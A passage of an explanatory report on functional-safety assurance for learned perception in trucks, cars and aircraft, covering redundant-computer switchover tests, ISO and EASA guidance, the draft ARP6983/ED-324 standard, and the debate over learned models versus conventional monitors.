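| Finding the faulty computer | 2.8 s | 2.4–2.5 s |
| Bringing the third computer into the pair | 0.44 s | 0.47 s |
| Total time to handle the fault | 3.21 s | 2.87 s |

Detecting the mismatch was fast, and most of the delay came from reactivating the network. On the bench, the third computer needed 1.2 seconds to reactivate the paused program and 0.8 seconds for its first run, compared with about 0.09 seconds for a normal run. Replaying stored images took another 0.6 seconds. The whole procedure took as little as 0.08 seconds with a small program that calculated pi. Stoffel proposes reserving the network's memory at startup and using a faster connection between the computers.

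Three seconds is about six times the half-second that Qutub and colleagues used as the critical time for a persistent false object. A truck at 80 km/h travels 71 metres in 3.2 seconds. Stoffel considers a car 50 metres ahead that brakes hard and stops after another 22 metres, which gives the truck 72 metres to stop. If the truck waited for the third computer to take over before braking, it would travel those 71 metres and need about 36 more to stop, so it would hit the car. If it began braking gently as soon as the hashes differed, it would stop 4.6 metres short of the car.

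Gentle braking would not help the truck follow a bend, so Stoffel suggests that the ASIL D microcontroller keep steering along the last valid path during the switchover and use its own radar to detect a braking vehicle ahead. This simple backup does not depend on the network.

The tests show that the mechanism works, but they do not show that the system meets ASIL D. Stoffel ran each test once, in one truck. The computers shared a network switch whose failure could disable them all, and the method does not yet work for programs whose output depends on earlier inputs. All three computers also used the same type of chip and the same software. Stoffel acknowledges that this would require a further analysis of shared faults, which the thesis did not include. The thesis also uses decomposition to handle random hardware faults, which is not the purpose that *ASIL Decomposition* describes.

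### Newer standards for cars and industry

ISO 26262 was written for conventional software, and ISO has marked the 2018 edition for revision. Two newer documents deal with AI directly.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. The design measures it describes include redundancy and monitoring. It combines three concerns that earlier standards treated separately: random hardware errors, systematic errors, and outputs that are not good enough even though nothing has failed. An argument for the pedestrian detector based only on duplicate chips would therefore be incomplete.

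ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, applies to AI and functional safety across industries. It covers both AI that performs a safety function and conventional safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe. As a technical report, it contains no binding requirements. ISO and IEC planned a three-part technical specification, TS 22440, to turn this material into requirements.

Engineers who follow either document still have to show that the two elements of a duplex fail independently. The earlier experiments with pairs of networks suggest that this is hard when both elements are learned models.

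### Aviation limits how critical a learned component can be

Aircraft engineers assign each function a development assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Levels A and B require the strictest development work. In a concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says it will at first accept learned components only if they contain no level A or B items. It also won't allow assurance levels to be reduced for items within a learned component. An applicant therefore can't put two level C networks in one component and argue that together they count as level B. Decomposition allows this kind of argument in cars. Separate learned components in one aircraft system may still have different levels.

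The same paper treats model errors differently from ordinary software faults. Aviation engineers do not normally calculate a failure probability for software. They control its development and apply probabilities to the hardware. For a learned component, EASA wants performance measurements that give a cautious estimate of how often each kind of failure will occur, where the safety assessment needs numbers. One suggested approach starts with the error rate on the training data and adds a margin for new data:

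error rate in operation ≤ error rate in training + generalisation gap.

If a detector missed one person in 10,000 during training, and engineers could show that its miss rate on new data was higher by at most one in 1,000, they could claim a miss rate of no more than 1.1 in 1,000. EASA points out that such rates are averages. A low average can hide a high miss rate for a small group, such as people in wheelchairs. The agency also acknowledges that linking machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis remains difficult, and refers to the white paper by Delseny and colleagues.

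EASA published this version of the paper, Issue 02, in March 2024. It covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. In June 2026, the agency released a proposed Issue 03 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent, and further techniques such as reinforcement learning. In a separate step towards binding rules, EASA published proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) for comment in November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act.

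Industry is preparing its own standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, calls ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, limits the first edition to models that learn from labelled examples and do not change after deployment. The edition covers aircraft functions only up to level C, so engineers cannot use it for a function that needs level A or B under the hazard analysis. For ground software, such as air traffic control systems, the draft goes one level higher than EASA's initial limit.

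The draft treats graphics processors, memory and sensors as ordinary hardware that can fail randomly. It treats the model as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A second processor can therefore support the hardware part of the safety case, but the evidence for the model has to come from its data, development and measured performance.

The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and originally planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A second edition is due to cover more techniques.

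### What cars use

In driver-assistance systems, the driver is the main backup. Stoffel describes Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but leaves them responsible for the car. It warns a driver who has closed their eyes for five seconds and brakes lightly after five more, but it does not stop the car in its lane. In 2022, Mercedes-Benz released a system that lets the driver stop watching the road, provided they can take over within several seconds.

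The Karlsruhe system takes three seconds to switch over, which is slower than the human reaction time of about 1.7 seconds that Stoffel compares it with. Stoffel also compares it favourably with BlueCruise's ten seconds, but that comparison is less relevant because BlueCruise keeps controlling the car while it checks the driver, whereas the truck's perception is in doubt during the switchover.

Waymo has described two backup arrangements for its driverless cars. Its earlier safety reports describe a second computer that ran in the background and was designed to bring the vehicle to a safe stop if the main one failed. This is a reduced fallback, because it only has to end the journey safely. In the 2026 description mentioned earlier, either of two computing engines can take over from the other. If they normally divide the work, the remaining one must have enough spare capacity to do all of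 it or drop some tasks.

When Tesla introduced its own computer in 2019, it described a design closer to a true duplex, in which each of the two chips worked out a plan for the car and the computer compared the plans before acting. Others can check that the chips have separate power supplies and memories by opening the computer. But how the chips divide the work depends on software, which Tesla can change with an update, so the 2019 description may not apply to a car today.

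NVIDIA's platform with two Thor chips lets the carmaker choose whether the chips run the same network and compare results, or run different tasks to provide more computing power. Two chips that each run the whole driving system provide only one chip's worth of useful computing, so a car advertised with both the combined computing power and full redundancy may not be able to have both at once.

Stoffel found that research vehicles carried up to ten personal computers, but this number did not include any redundancy for safety.

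### What aircraft use

Conventional flight computers have much more redundancy. The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three lanes built around different processors. The Airbus A330 has three primary and two secondary flight control computers, which differ in hardware and software. Each Airbus computer is a self-checking pair, with a command channel and a monitoring channel, and it switches itself off if the two disagree.

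Comparing the outputs of redundant flight computers works partly because the calculations are small and well defined. The computers turn pilot commands and measurements such as airspeed into positions for the control surfaces, and different processors given the same data should produce nearly the same answer. If one result is far from the others, something is probably broken. But two separately trained pedestrian detectors can disagree even when both computers are working correctly, so copying the architecture of a flight computer does not give them the same protection.

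The first learned functions in aircraft have less critical jobs. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first approvals to be for systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. If such a warning system stops working, the pilots can keep flying with their usual instruments. Landing guidance is more demanding. Daedalean has tested a learned system that displays guidance on a tablet in the cockpit of an Eclipse jet, and EASA uses a similar system as a worked example in its concept paper. Another example, developed with Boeing, concerns automatic taxiing. These tests and case studies do not amount to approval for passenger flights.

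A pilot may become a less dependable backup as an AI system becomes more reliable. EASA warns that people may come to depend on such a system without understanding its limits, and are then more likely to make errors when it fails. If a warning system misses one runway overrun in thousands of landings, a crew that no longer checks for itself could miss it too.

### Should the model carry the safety requirement?

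Engineers disagree about whether a learned model can ever be responsible for safety, or whether a conventional monitor should always have that role. The decomposition rule allows both approaches. A split into B and B gives the learned model part of the responsibility, while a split into D and QM leaves it all with the monitor.

The argument for a monitor is that people can understand and test it. SAE International and EUROCAE explain that engineers can trace conventional code to the requirement it fulfils, but cannot directly do the same for the inner workings of a trained network. EASA expects that developers will not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough, and suggests that in such cases they check the model's output and switch to a traditional backup if necessary. The monitor may need to be independent of the model, and it cannot make up for a missing safety assessment. Simplex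 designs follow the same principle. For aircraft functions at levels A and B, EASA's current limit leaves little alternative to keeping the critical requirement outside the learned component.

The argument for giving the model some responsibility is that a monitor can only check what it can recognise. The lidar program described earlier cannot read a red traffic light or tell that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road. Developers chose machine learning for these tasks because conventional methods did not work well enough. If a conventional monitor could judge every answer, the learned model would often be unnecessary. A second learned model could act as the monitor, but it would need the same kind of evidence as the first.

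The two approaches suit different parts of the same system. A lidar monitor can meet the requirement to avoid large stationary obstacles, with a speed limit calculated from its range. The learned model has to meet at least part of the requirement to stop at red lights, so its developers need evidence of how often it is wrong. The draft aviation standard offers a way to produce this evidence up to level C. In a car, running a red light can kill people, so the requirement to stop is likely to have a high ASIL.
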